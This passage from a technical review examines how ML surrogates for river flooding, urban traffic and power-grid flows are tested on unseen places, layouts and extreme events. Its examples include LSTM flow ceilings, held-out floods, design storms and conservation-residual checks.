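| Another basin, without a gauge | Proxy-basin test: tune on gauged basin A, test on gauged basin B, then swap | Proxy-basin differential test: tune on dry years in A and test on wet years in B, then swap |

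In Klemeš's proxy-basin test, a model tuned on one river basin must give acceptable results on a second, and the reverse, since one good result can be luck. The test was designed for models that a hydrologist tunes to one basin at a time. A learned model that trains on thousands of rivers at once needs a larger version, such as the evaluation of Google's river model, which left out a tenth of the gauges at a time.

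Even then the choice of gauges matters. Large rivers have several gauges, and one that stands a few kilometres below another records almost the same flow. If the upper gauge is in the training set and the lower one in the test set, the test resembles the averaging rule above. It is safer to hold back every gauge in a basin together. If the model will serve a region with almost no gauges, testers should hold back a whole region that has many. (Changed conditions include floods larger than any on record, which need tests of their own.)

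### One valley, or any terrain

The emulator of the lower Têt covers a single valley, so it will be used on the same terrain it was trained on. It therefore makes sense to test it on unseen floods rather than unseen places. Mercier and colleagues trained on 40 of their 56 simulated floods and tested on the other 16, keeping all the time steps of each flood in the same set.

They scored the emulator partly on its flood maps. They laid a 25-metre grid over the valley, marked each of about 276,000 points as flooded or dry, and calculated the critical success index:

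$$\text{CSI}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

The score uses hits, false alarms and misses, as precision and recall do, but counts map points instead of floods and treats the simulator's map as the truth. For a held-out flood with a peak of 3,400 cubic metres a second, the best version of the emulator scored 0.798 six hours ahead, with a point counted as flooded if its water was deeper than 30 centimetres. The emulator was therefore wrong on about one in five of the points that either map showed as flooded. Its map was also smoother than the simulator's, with less fine detail.

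The 16 held-out floods were probably similar to floods in the training set. Among the 56 floods, those of the same shape have peaks only about 200 cubic metres a second apart. Mercier and colleagues do not report how they chose the 16. If they chose at random, there was a 93% chance that the training set contained a neighbour of the held-out flood peaking at about 3,400, meaning a flood of the same shape at 3,200 or 3,600. A simple check would be to average the simulator's maps for those two floods and score the result in the same way. If the average also scores about 0.8, the network adds little to what the stored maps already provide. Holding back all 14 floods of one shape would be a harder test and would need no new simulations.

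Two features of the test make the emulator look slightly better than it is. First, it was given the exact inflow at every step, and supplying this inflow to every point of the mesh improved the forecasts more than any other change Mercier and colleagues tried. In an emergency, as they acknowledge, the inflow is itself a forecast that may change by the hour. Second, they compared six versions of the emulator on the same 16 floods, with no separate floods for choosing between versions. With six versions this probably inflates the score only a little, but a supplier who tried 200 could get a good score by luck.

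The emulator's tests do not cover a new embankment. Bed height is one of the emulator's inputs, but at each point the height was the same in all 56 simulations, so the training data contain no example of what happens when it changes. An engineer could add the embankment to the simulator's mesh in an afternoon, but the emulator would need new simulations and more training.

To build an emulator that works on new terrain, Khalifa and Fishbain ran 210 HEC-RAS simulations of flash floods in four dry areas of the United States, each on a different piece of terrain, and held back seven from each area. Their network takes a patch of 32 by 32 cells, 320 metres on a side, and predicts how the depth will change in the next hour. They divided its error by the error of a forecast of no change, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that forecast. The median was 0.11 on patches from the held-out simulations.

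That figure depends on giving the network the simulator's true water depths around each patch's edge one hour ahead. No forecaster would have those depths, and the rules of Holmberg and colleagues would forbid using them. To forecast a whole area, Khalifa and Fishbain had to estimate them. They started from the present depths, predicted every patch, used the predictions as new edge values, moved the patch boundaries, and repeated this until the predictions settled.

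| What the network forecast | Median error relative to "no change" |
|---|---|
| Single patches, with true edge depths | 0.11 |
| Whole area, from the start of the simulation | 0.90 |
| Whole area, from 70 minutes in | 0.92 |
| Whole area, from about 2½ hours in | 0.64 |
| Whole area, from 3½ hours in | 0.42 |

The emulator was hardly better than assuming that nothing would happen in the first stage of a flood, which is the stage that matters most for a flash-flood warning. Khalifa and Fishbain suggest that a dry landscape gives the network little information, and that few of its training examples showed dry ground becoming wet.

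Their test was also easier than a test on a new region, because the held-out terrain came from the same four areas as the training terrain, and in three of those areas every simulation used the same inflow curve. They predicted a single hour at a time and did not measure how errors grow when each prediction is used to make the next, as happens in the Têt emulator's twelve-step forecasts. The obvious next test would be to hold out one of the four areas completely.

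### New street policies and new cities

Traffic surrogates raise similar questions about unseen policies and cities as flood surrogates do about unseen floods and valleys. Natterer, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning surrogates for agent-based models in transportation policy analysis*, trained a graph-based emulator on 10,000 runs of an agent-based simulation of Paris. Each run tests a policy that halves the capacity of main roads in some of the city's 20 districts, and the emulator predicts how traffic changes on each of more than 30,000 road segments. Its $R^2$, which has the same formula as the NSE but is computed across road segments instead of days, was 0.91 overall and 0.98 on the primary roads where the policy applies.

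Twenty districts allow $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ combinations, so 10,000 runs cover about 1% of them. Each combination has 210 others that differ from it in only one or two districts, and on average two of those will be among the 10,000. A randomly chosen test case therefore usually closely resembles a case in the training set. This is acceptable if the planner is searching for the best combination of districts, because the combinations in that search will also resemble training cases. However, the test does not show whether the surrogate can predict the effects of a congestion charge. Natterer and colleagues state that a new type of policy or a new city requires new simulations and more training.

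No surrogate could reach an $R^2$ of 1 here, because the simulation itself contains random draws. If the simulated traffic on a road varies between runs with variance $\sigma^2$, and the emulator misses the true average by $\varepsilon$, then the expected squared error against a single run is

$$\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2$$

Even a perfect emulator would score $\sigma^2$, so testers who want to measure $\varepsilon$ should run each held-out policy several times and compare the emulator with the average of those runs.

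A good citywide score can also hide weak spots. In *Graph Neural Network Approach to Predict the Effects of Road Capacity Reduction*, Natterer (2024) reports that an earlier version of the Paris emulator did well on major streets but had trouble with policies covering a small area and with traffic that moved to streets outside the policy area. A council planning a small scheme should therefore ask for a test on small schemes, with a separate score for the surrounding streets, because nearby residents usually want to know where the displaced cars will go.

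In a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Inductive Graph-based Surrogate Models for Transportation Policy Evaluation across Cities*, Basu (2025) found that the best design reached an $R^2$ of about 0.9 when the training and test cases came from the same cities, but carried over to unseen cities only to a limited degree. Basu then briefly trained the model further on about 2% of the simulated cases for Landshut, a town in Bavaria, and $R^2$ there rose to about 0.95, compared with about 0.88 for a model trained only on a similarly small set of cases. Training on other cities first thus cut the unexplained variation from about 12% to 5%. This saves computing time, but planners in the new city still have to build a simulation and calibrate it against traffic counts, which takes most of the effort.

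Models that estimate traffic on streets without sensors need to be tested on side streets as well as busy roads. *Reconstructing hourly traffic on every street of a capital* (2026) estimates traffic on every street in Paris from counters on only 4.9% of road segments. Earlier benchmarks for this task started from data that covered every street and chose the sensors at random, but real cities usually put counters on busy roads. Testers who hold back a few real counters learn how well the model does on busy roads, but they need temporary counts to test it on side streets. A model that forecasts detector readings should be tested on a later year than its training data, preferably one in which a road opened or closed.

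### Why opening a line changes the function

Operators open power lines for repairs, and faults open them without notice. Consider a generator that sends power $P$ to a town over two identical lines. If the voltages are at their nominal values and the lines have no resistance, the AC power flow equations reduce to

$$P=2b\sin\theta$$

where $b$ is the strength of each line and $\theta$ the angle between the voltages at the two ends. With $P=1$ and $b=5$, the angle is 5.7 degrees. If one line opens, the equation becomes $P=b\sin\theta$ and the angle is 11.5 degrees. Demand has not changed, but the right answer has doubled. A surrogate that trained with both lines in service will be wrong at every level of demand, including levels for which it had thousands of examples, and more data from the intact grid would not help. In a real grid the power spreads over all the remaining lines, so one outage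 can shift voltages over a wide area.

One approach is to give the surrogate the new layout as an input. Jolotia and Pareek (2026), in *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening*, tested this with PowerFlowNet, a graph neural network that takes the list of lines in service. They trained it on an intact grid and then opened the one or two most heavily loaded lines. The table shows the average voltage error, as a percentage of nominal voltage, for PowerFlowNet and for their own method.

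| Benchmark grid and model | Intact grid | One line open | Two lines open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 buses, PowerFlowNet | 0.006% | 0.50% | 1.5% |
| 30 buses, Jolotia and Pareek's method | 0.007% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| 118 buses, PowerFlowNet | 0.007% | 0.14% | 0.16% |
| 118 buses, Jolotia and Pareek's method | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

PowerFlowNet's errors rose about 20-fold to 230-fold, even though it was given the correct layout. Its training data included no changes in layout, so it could not learn their effects. Operators often keep voltages within about 5% of nominal, and an average error of 1.5% uses up a good part of that margin.

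Jolotia and Pareek's method corrects the output. They train a network on the intact grid to predict how far each quantity lies from its average, in units of its usual spread. After an outage they solve 400 cases exactly on the new layout, calculate the new average $\bar{y}$ and the new spread $W^{-1}$ (a matrix that also captures how the quantities vary together), and convert the network's prediction $\hat z$ back:

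$$\hat y=W^{-1}\hat z+\bar y$$

In the two-line example, opening a line roughly doubles both the average angle and its spread, so this rescaling removes nearly all of the error. The method also worked for all 166 single-line outages tested on the 118-bus grid.

The tests covered only outages that leave the grid connected and for which the exact solver finds an answer. Some of the outages for which the solver fails may be the ones an operator most needs to know about, and a surrogate produces voltages for them anyway.

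Solving the 400 cases for each outage also takes substantial computation. A planner who wants to try 10,000 combinations of demand and wind for each outage would easily save more computation than that by using the surrogate. A control room that checks 10,000 outages every few minutes needs only one solution for each, at the present demand, so preparing the surrogate would take 400 times as much work as solving the problem directly.

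Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026), in *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*, avoid the extra solved cases by adjusting the network's inputs. An open line has the same effect on the grid as a line that stays in service while extra power at its two ends cancels its flow, so a network trained only on the intact grid can handle the outage. The right adjustment depends on the answer, so they start with a guess and update it after each prediction. In the two-line example, using the approximation $\sin\theta\approx\theta$, the intact grid gives an angle of 0.1 radians. At that angle the open line would carry 0.5 if it were in service, so they add 0.5 to the generator's output, subtract it at the town, and get 0.15. The next rounds give 0.175 and 0.1875, approaching the correct 0.2.

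On the 118-bus grid, the procedure converged within 50 iterations for all 17 plotted outages. Errors were close to those for the intact grid in most of these outages and noticeably larger in a few. The adjusted inputs can lie well outside ordinary demand, so the neural network must be trained and tested on a wider range of inputs than the grid normally produces.

The surrogate was only modestly faster. For 17,700 cases it took 3.9 seconds, compared with 8.7 for a Newton–Raphson solver that started from the solution for the intact grid and 4.7 for an exact method that reuses earlier calculations. The surrogate ran on a GPU and the other two on a CPU. Rahman and colleagues expect the surrogate's speed advantage to grow with the size of the grid.

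Splitting cases at random can hide a surrogate's poor accuracy on new layouts. In *Enhancing Power Flow Estimation with Topology-Aware Gated Graph Neural Networks*, Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues (2025) solved 12,000 cases on each of four benchmark grids and divided them at random into training, validation and test sets. Only 5% of the cases had a line out or a changed transformer setting, so even if the error were ten times larger in those cases, the average over the whole test set would rise by only 45%. The smallest grid has 41 lines and transformers, so nearly every outage in its test set must also have occurred in training. Jadhav and colleagues present the test as evidence on "unseen operating conditions and topology variations", but it is weak evidence for new layouts, though good evidence for new levels of demand.

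### Moving to a larger grid

Solving thousands of cases on a large grid takes a lot of computation, so developers would like to train surrogates on small grids and apply them to large ones. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) trained three graph neural networks on benchmark grids of 30, 57 and 118 buses and tested them on an unseen 500-bus grid. They scored each network by its average balance residual across the buses and compared that score with the score of the same design trained on the 500-bus grid.

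Training on all three small grids together did about as well as training on the 118-bus grid alone, but both did worse than training on the 500-bus grid, so variety among small grids did not make up for the lack of a large one. Training the networks to reduce the power imbalance, rather than to match a solver's answers, helped two of the three designs. The third, CANOS-PF, already had a penalty for imbalance in its training.

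Randomly varying the electrical properties of the lines during training helped most. It cut CANOS-PF's error on the 500-bus grid by 54.6% when the model trained on the 118-bus grid and by 41.6% when it trained on all three. Randomly removing additional lines and generators did not consistently help and sometimes made the results worse, possibly because some of the altered grids had no valid solution.

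The averages understate how badly the networks can fail. Sanghi and colleagues found that the imbalance at the worst bus could be 45 times the mean, and in one case it was 775 against a mean of 17. An operator needs accurate predictions at every bus, so a test on a new grid should report the imbalance at the worst bus as well as the mean.

CANOS-PF came closest to success. With varied line properties, its worst-bus error nearly matched that of the version trained on the 500-bus grid. However, Sanghi and colleagues chose the settings for all their networks on smaller grids, so the version trained on the 500-bus grid may have fallen short of its best, and the real gap may be wider. They also tested on only one large grid, and a network that does well on one unseen grid may do badly on another.

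## Testing conditions more extreme than the training record

A surrogate can fail even on a river whose gauge supplied its training data if a storm brings more water than that gauge has ever recorded. Flood agencies most need a good forecast during such storms, but they have very few past events to check one against.

### What a short record can show

A 100-year flood has a 1% chance each year, so the chance that a 30-year record contains at least one is

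$$1-0.99^{30}\approx 0.26$$

A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year, so about three in four 30-year records contain none. The size of the 100-year flood is also uncertain, because hydrologists estimate it by fitting a curve to the largest flow of each year and reading off a value near or beyond the end of the data.

A perfect score on a handful of floods proves little. If a model misses a share $p$ of large floods, it has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ of catching $n$ in a row. The largest $p$ that a perfect score leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, solves

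$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A model that caught all ten floods in its test could still be missing about a quarter of them. To show that it misses fewer than 5%, it would have to catch 59 in a row, and a single gauge would need about 3,000 years to record 59 floods of 50-year size.

Pooling many gauges gives more extreme floods to test on, but fewer independent ones than the total count. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, tested models on 498 US catchments over 19 years. Only 84 of those catchment-years had a flood above the 100-year level. One storm can flood many neighbouring catchments, so those 84 floods probably came from far fewer storms.

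### Withheld floods and invented storms

Testers can work around the shortage of extreme floods by removing the largest known floods from the training data and then testing the model on them. This lets them compare the forecast with a measured flow, but the model they test is weaker than the one an agency would use, because an agency would include those floods in training. The split also uses up data. An LSTM uses the preceding year of weather for each prediction, so testers must leave a one-year gap between the training and test periods to prevent leakage.

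Alternatively, testers can keep all the training data and feed the finished model a design storm. This is an amount of rain, for a given duration and return period, that engineers estimate statistically and use to size drains and dams. The storm can be any size, and the test uses the same model that will go into service. But no gauge has measured the river's response, so testers have to judge the prediction by what hydrologists expect. They usually expect the runoff fraction, the share of the rain that ends up in the river, to stay the same or rise as storms get bigger, because the soil fills up. The method also changes the rain without changing the day's temperature or sunshine, and that combination may not appear in the training data.

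### A ceiling on predicted flow

Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) ran a design-storm test in Switzerland in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*. They trained an ensemble of five LSTMs on ten years of daily data from 196 catchments. The ensemble performed very well by the usual measure, with a median NSE of 0.84 in a later test period.

They then picked 25 catchments that had a weather station inside or within 2.5 km, and found 201 days of very heavy rain there in the test period. They replaced the rain on those days with the official Swiss estimates for storms with return periods of 50, 100 and 300 years, lasting one, three or five days. For comparison, they gave the same storms to a hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a bucket model that calculates the flow.

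In the three catchments with the strongest response, one-day rainfall rose by 39% between the 50-year and the 300-year storm. The hybrid's peak flow rose by 51%, but the LSTM's rose by only 6%, so the LSTM's peak flow per millimetre of rain fell by about a quarter. The gap between the two models was smaller across the largest events in all 25 catchments, where rainfall rose by 43%, the LSTM's peak by 25% and the hybrid's by 48%.

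The LSTM levels off because its design sets a ceiling. At each step the network passes on a list of numbers $y_j=o_j\tanh(c_j)$, where $c_j$ is an entry in its memory and $o_j$ a gate. A final layer turns the list into a flow, with weights $w_j$ and a constant $b$ that stay fixed after training:

$$Q=b+\sum_j w_j y_j$$

The gate lies between 0 and 1 and the tanh between −1 and 1, so no $y_j$ can go beyond −1 or 1. It follows that

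$$Q<b+\sum_j|w_j|$$

whatever the weather. With two entries, weights of 3 and −2 and a constant of 1, the flow could never exceed 6. (The network works in rescaled units, which a last step converts back to flow.)

The Swiss LSTMs could not forecast flows above a ceiling that averaged 73 mm a day, measured as the depth of water that would cover the whole catchment. For a 100 km² catchment, that is about 84 cubic metres a second. The largest flood in the training data was 183 mm a day, or about 212 cubic metres a second in a catchment of the same size.

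In practice the LSTM's predicted streamflow levelled off even lower, at 60 mm a day. Baste and colleagues gave it 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days, far beyond anything realistic, and its predictions still did not exceed 60 mm a day.

The gates explain most of the difference. The memory updates as $c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tilde c_t$, where the candidate update $\tilde c_t$ is a tanh, so one day of weather can add at most 1 to an entry's magnitude, however hard it rains. Baste and colleagues counted an entry as saturated when its tanh passed 0.9, which requires $c$ to reach about 1.47, so an entry that starts at zero needs at least two days. This fits their finding that many entries stayed unsaturated in one-day storms, even at 1,000 mm, and that more saturated in three-day storms.

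The gates also depend on the rain. Baste and colleagues found that in most one-day storms the input gate filtered out the new rain, or the forget gate discarded most of the existing memory. Loosening only the final tanh would not fix this problem.

They tried larger networks and more data, and both helped. The table gives flows in millimetres a day.

| Network | Training data | Ceiling | Highest flow produced | Largest flow in training |
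|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 memory entries | Switzerland | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 memory entries | Switzerland | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 memory entries | Switzerland and 531 US catchments | 194 | 110 | 299 |

The ceiling rose much faster than the flows the model produced, so a supplier who quotes only the ceiling will overstate the gain. Other changes helped less. Giving extra weight to the largest error in training raised the ceiling to about 101, but the highest predicted flows did not rise to match, and the median NSE fell to 0.75. A newer LSTM design with exponential gates had a lower ceiling, about 66.

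The ceiling on predicted flow gives an agency more reason for concern than the falling runoff fraction. The fraction conflicts with hydrological expectation, not with a measurement, and Baste and colleagues accept that real catchments can behave in more complicated ways. They also applied rain measured at a single station to whole catchments, which probably exaggerates the storms. These caveats don't apply to the ceiling, because the training data contained 66 days with flows above 73 mm and the networks still could not reproduce them after 20 passes through the data.

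Anyone with the trained weights can calculate the ceiling in seconds and compare it with the flood that a town's defences have to withstand. The ceiling matters most in small, steep, wet catchments. A large lowland river may never carry 20 mm a day, so a ceiling of 73 mm a day has no effect there.

### What happened when researchers withheld real floods

Frame and colleagues set out to test the common belief that learned models become unreliable in extremes. They compared four models:

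- an ordinary LSTM;
- a mass-conserving LSTM, whose memory holds millimetres of water that it cannot create or destroy;
- the Sacramento model, a bucket model that US forecasters have long used;
- version 2 of the US National Water Model.

In their hardest test, they trained or calibrated the first three models only on years whose largest flood was no bigger than a 5-year flood, then tested them on years with larger floods. The medians across catchments were as follows.

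| Model | NSE | Error in the highest 2% of flows | Timing error of peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.81 | −17% | 0.36 days |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.77 | −24% | 0.42 days |
| Sacramento model | 0.66 | −31% | 0.72 days |
| National Water Model | 0.67 | −20% | 0.62 days |

The LSTM predicted the size of flood peaks with the lowest average error in every class of withheld flood except those with return periods of 25 to 100 years, where the National Water Model did slightly better. The National Water Model had an advantage because NOAA had calibrated it on 2009 to 2013, which is inside the test period, without leaving out large floods. Frame and colleagues concluded that the common belief that data-driven models are unreliable for extreme events was wrong.

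The researchers expected the mass-conserving LSTM to do better than an ordinary LSTM in big storms, because an ordinary LSTM can lose the extra water, but it did not. Their explanation is that a constraint only narrows the set of functions a network can learn, so it helps only if it makes a good solution easier to find in training.

*Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) gives a more concrete reason. It examines four of the largest floods in a similar US dataset, and in two of them the river carried more water than the recorded rain. The rain gauges may have missed part of the storm, or old snow may have melted. A model that conserves water cannot produce a flood from unrecorded rain, but an ordinary LSTM can learn to compensate for rain records that are too low.

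Acuña Espinoza and colleagues repeated the withholding test on 531 US catchments with an LSTM, the bucket model HBV, and a hybrid that combined an LSTM with 16 copies of HBV. The LSTM was slightly better for floods with return periods up to 25 years. For rarer floods, the LSTM and the hybrid were about equal, and retraining them from different random starting points changed the results by more than the gap between them. For floods with return periods above 100 years, all three models had typical errors close to 60%.

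The LSTM's calculated ceiling was 83.9 mm a day, and the highest flow it predicted was 78.9 mm a day. In a group of rainy catchments in the Pacific Northwest, the hybrid clearly did better than the LSTM on the rarest floods. Of the ten catchments there with the largest errors, seven had floods above the ceiling.

The hybrid had no upper limit on its predictions, but it still underestimated the largest floods. This was partly because HBV sends all rain through stores that drain gradually, so it has no path for water that runs straight off the surface in a cloudburst. The network could speed up the response by adjusting one parameter, but in intense storms that parameter reached the end of its permitted range.

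### Why the same kind of network passes one test and fails the other

Daniel Klotz is a co-author of all three studies, and Acuña Espinoza and Ralf Loritz worked on both of the later ones, so the results do not come from rival research groups. The tests measure different things.

The size of a 100-year flood depends on the catchment. On a dry plain it might be 15 mm a day, which an ordinary winter storm produces in a wet mountain catchment. If an LSTM trains on hundreds of catchments, its training data may include thousands of days with such flows, even if the tester removed every large flood from the dry catchment's own record. Withholding those floods therefore largely tests whether the model can apply what it learned on one river to another, which LSTMs do well. A rare flood exceeds everything in the training data only in the wettest catchments, where Baste and colleagues found their starkest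 results.

If the LSTM failed badly in 20 of the 500 catchments, the median across all 500 would hardly change, so an agency responsible for one of the 20 should not be reassured by it.

The studies also addressed different questions. Frame and colleagues tested whether the LSTM was worse than its competitors, and it generally was not. An error of 60% on a 100-year flood matches the competition but is still far too large for deciding which streets to evacuate. Google's global model, also an LSTM, performed poorly on 50- and 100-year floods under every scoring rule its critics tried.

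### Hybrids with a fast path for heavy rain

All three studies used daily data, so they don't show how the models behave hour by hour. *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026) describes an hourly hybrid that covers more than 800,000 US river reaches. Chaopeng Shen, who promotes this approach, leads the work. Unlike the earlier hybrid, this one includes a runoff path for rain that falls faster than the soil can absorb it.

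A flood counted as caught if its predicted peak was within 20% of the real one and no more than three hours early or late. For floods of 50 years and above, the hybrid caught 33% more than version 3 of the National Water Model and 159% more than LSTM-TRoute, a system that combines LSTMs with a river-routing model. The 159% margin is less impressive than it looks because LSTM-TRoute is a weak representative of LSTMs, with a median hourly NSE of 0.36, well below the National Water Model's 0.46.

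A stronger hourly LSTM, which the team tested on a smaller set of catchments, gives a fairer comparison. Its overall NSE was slightly higher than the hybrid's, 0.73 against 0.71. On floods with return periods above 100 years, the LSTM's median error in peak size was 59%, and the hybrid's was about a third lower. The two models used different rainfall data, which may explain some of the gap.

The fast path raised the hybrid's median NSE only from 0.706 to 0.710, but it reduced the errors in flood peaks for every return period. Without a separate score for peaks, the developers could easily have discarded the fast path.

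Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with an LSTM in a design-storm test from *HydroTuring*, a set of automatic physics tests for river models. They ran publicly released weights from the same family as Google's 2024 model on an invented catchment and scaled the largest storm up to ten times its size. The LSTM sent 35 mm (7%) of the 526 mm of added rain to the river, although the soil could hold only 320 mm in total. A simple bucket model that conserves water sent 56% to 100%. A hybrid built around HBV passed the same test.

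The invented catchment and its weather match no real place, and the test had to use stand-ins for some of the LSTM's usual inputs. These artificial conditions could partly explain the failure, and the result does not apply directly to Flood Hub.

To check the storm test, the benchmark's developers wrote a deliberately faulty model that could never produce more than 25 mm of runoff a day, then tested it ten times with different random weather. It passed four times. One design storm is therefore too few, and the benchmark now requires a model to pass under three different sets of weather.

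### Rain forecasts in record-breaking weather

Google's current river model takes some of its forecast rain from GraphCast, a learned weather model. If learned weather models underestimate rainfall in record storms, a river model that relies on them will receive too little rain, however well it handles design storms.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that ECMWF's high-resolution physics model, HRES, forecast record-breaking weather better than learned models did. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) dispute what this means in *Beyond the record*, but they summarize the evidence as showing that GraphCast and two similar models predicted too few heat, cold and wind records and underestimated their severity, with larger errors when records were broken by wider margins. Sebastian Engelke, a co-author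 of the Zhang and Fischer study, said in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. The release suggests adding simulated extremes to the training data and building hybrid models.

Testing only on days with extreme weather can make a physics model look better than GraphCast because their forecasts represent different things. GraphCast is trained to minimize squared error, which pushes it toward predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that on 100 similar days there is a 20% chance of 100 mm of rain and an 80% chance of 10 mm. The average is 28 mm, so a perfect forecast of the average never predicts a storm above 50 mm. A physics model that simulates one possible outcome might predict a storm on 20 of the days. If it picks those days at random, on average four of its storm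 forecasts will be right and 16 will be wrong. A test limited to the 20 days when the storm came would count four hits for the physics model and none for the average forecast, and would leave out the 16 false alarms.

Forecasters can avoid the problem by comparing ensembles, which are sets of alternative forecasts used to give each outcome a probability, and by scoring them on every day. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) did this for heat over land in 2022. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the learned ensemble WeatherNext 2.

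A routine statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, so by this measure the ensemble caught up without a new model. It still trailed on the Brier score, which compares the forecast probability with each day's outcome and so counts false alarms too. For records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the uncorrected ensemble by 24%, while the corrected ensemble improved on it by 14%.

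Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind. They were better on heat and cold at nearly every lead time. As records were broken by larger margins, their advantage grew for heat and shrank for wind. When the team returned to older single forecasts, changing only the dataset used as ground truth sometimes reversed the ranking of the models.

Rain is much patchier than heat, which varies smoothly over large areas. The most relevant evidence for floods comes from Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), whose *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* included record 24-hour rainfall in 2020. GraphCast beat HRES at every lead time from one to ten days, with the largest margins at short lead times. In parallel work on records in 2022, they found that the learned models' errors were mainly missed records, while those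 of HRES were mainly false alarms.

Two features of the test limit its usefulness to a flood service. Biegert and colleagues first converted each model's forecasts into probabilities with a correction fitted to the same year's data, so they measured how much information a forecast contains rather than whether its raw rainfall amount is right. A river model that uses the raw amount gets no such correction unless it learned one in training. They also averaged the rain over grid cells about 170 km across at the equator. A 100 km² catchment covers less than half a percent of such a cell, so a cloudburst that floods it may barely change the average. Good scores for record rain at that scale are encouraging for large rivers but are little evidence of skill on flash floods.

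### Extremes that a simulator can supply

Emulators are easier to test on extreme conditions than models trained on observations, because the reference model can simulate events that have never happened. The Têt emulator was trained on floods that peak between 1,000 and 3,600 cubic metres a second. Its developers could simulate a flood peaking at 4,500 in about ten hours and compare the resulting map with the emulator's. The extra water would reach ground that probably stayed dry in all 56 existing simulations, so a separate score for that ground would be the most informative result. If the emulator does badly, they can add the new flood to its training data, which the developers of an observation-trained model cannot do.

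For power grids, the solver is fast enough to check thousands of extreme cases, so there is little excuse for leaving them out. In the earlier example, two identical lines of strength 5 carry power to a town, so $P=10\sin\theta$. Suppose a surrogate is trained on transfers up to 5, where the angle is 30 degrees. An LSTM's predictions level off outside its training range, but many other networks extrapolate in roughly a straight line. The table shows what a straight-line extrapolation would predict.

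| Power to the town | Correct angle | Straight-line extrapolation | Power that the extrapolated angle would deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30° | 30° | 5 |
| 9 | 64° | 56° | 8.3 |
| 11 | None | 70° | 9.4 |

At 9 the surrogate underestimates the strain on the lines. At 11 there is no correct angle, because the two lines can carry at most 10, and a real grid would be heading for a blackout. The surrogate still returns 70 degrees, which looks normal. Putting that angle back into the equation reveals the error, because the result is only 9.4, not 11. Testers should include impossible cases like this in the test set and count how often the surrogate, or a check on its output, flags them.

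Testing an emulator against a simulator cannot reveal the simulator's own errors, and this is a larger problem for roads. A traffic simulation calibrated on ordinary weekdays can produce any number of evacuations for an emulator to train on. The emulator may match them closely, but if drivers fleeing a flood choose routes differently from commuters, both models will put the queues on the wrong roads. An agency would need traffic counts from a real evacuation before it could treat a close match between the two models as strong evidence that the emulator can forecast evacuations.

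## Checking that water, vehicles and power are conserved

A tester can check whether a forecast conserves water, vehicles or power without knowing what really happened. Conservation checks are therefore useful for design storms, untried street policies and new grid layouts, where there are no measurements to compare with. But a forecast can balance perfectly and still be wrong.

### Computing the balance residual

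The balance residual is the amount of water, vehicles or power that a prediction creates or destroys. For a series of flood maps it is

$$R=V(t_2)-V(t_1)-\int_{t_1}^{t_2}\left(Q_{\text{in}}-Q_{\text{out}}\right)dt,\qquad V(t)=\sum_i h_i(t)\,A_i$$

where $h_i$ is the predicted depth in map cell $i$, $A_i$ is the cell's area, and the two $Q$ terms are the flows across the edge of the map. Rain counts as inflow, and water that soaks away counts as outflow.

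Suppose a river brings 500 cubic metres of water a second onto a plain for an hour and carries 250 away. The plain must store $(500-250)\times3{,}600$, or 0.9 million cubic metres. If the surrogate's maps show 1.1 million, it has created 0.2 million cubic metres of water, which is 11% of the 1.8 million that flowed in.

An extra 200,000 cubic metres of water in one hour adds one centimetre of depth across a 20 km² flood plain. If the surrogate repeats the error every hour for six hours, the plain gains six centimetres. If the extra water from a single hour collects in one square kilometre of streets, it stands 20 centimetres deep there. Testers should therefore report the residual as a depth as well as a percentage, and add it up over the whole forecast.

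For a stretch of road that holds $N$ vehicles, the residual is

$$R=N(t_2)-N(t_1)-(q_{\text{in}}-q_{\text{out}})\,\Delta t$$

If 1,800 vehicles an hour enter a stretch of road and 1,500 leave, it must gain 25 vehicles in five minutes. A surrogate that shows a gain of 40 has created 15 vehicles, a tenth of the 150 that entered. If the flows come from road detectors rather than the surrogate, the residual also contains the detectors' errors. A detector that misses 2% of the vehicles entering misses 36 an hour, so after three hours the count would be off by more than 100 even if the forecast were perfect.

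On a grid the residual at each bus is the known generation minus demand, less the power that the predicted voltages and angles imply:

$$\Delta P_i=P_i^{\text{set}}-P_i(\hat V,\hat\theta),\qquad \Delta Q_i=Q_i^{\text{set}}-Q_i(\hat V,\hat\theta)$$

Small errors in voltage angle can leave large residuals. For small angles, the flow on a line is roughly the angle difference between its ends divided by its reactance (its opposition to alternating current). If the reactance is 0.01 per unit on a 100 MVA reference scale, an error of 0.1° (0.00175 radians) in the angle difference makes the flow wrong by 0.175 per unit, or about 17 MW.

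One end of the line then appears to send 17 MW too much and the other to receive 17 MW too much. The two errors cancel when summed over the whole grid, so the tester has to check every bus. If the surrogate sets the angle 0.1° too high at both ends, the flow between them is still correct. The size of the angle errors therefore matters less than how they differ between neighbouring buses.

### Four remedies

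Developers can try to reduce the residual during training, or design the model so that a balance always holds.

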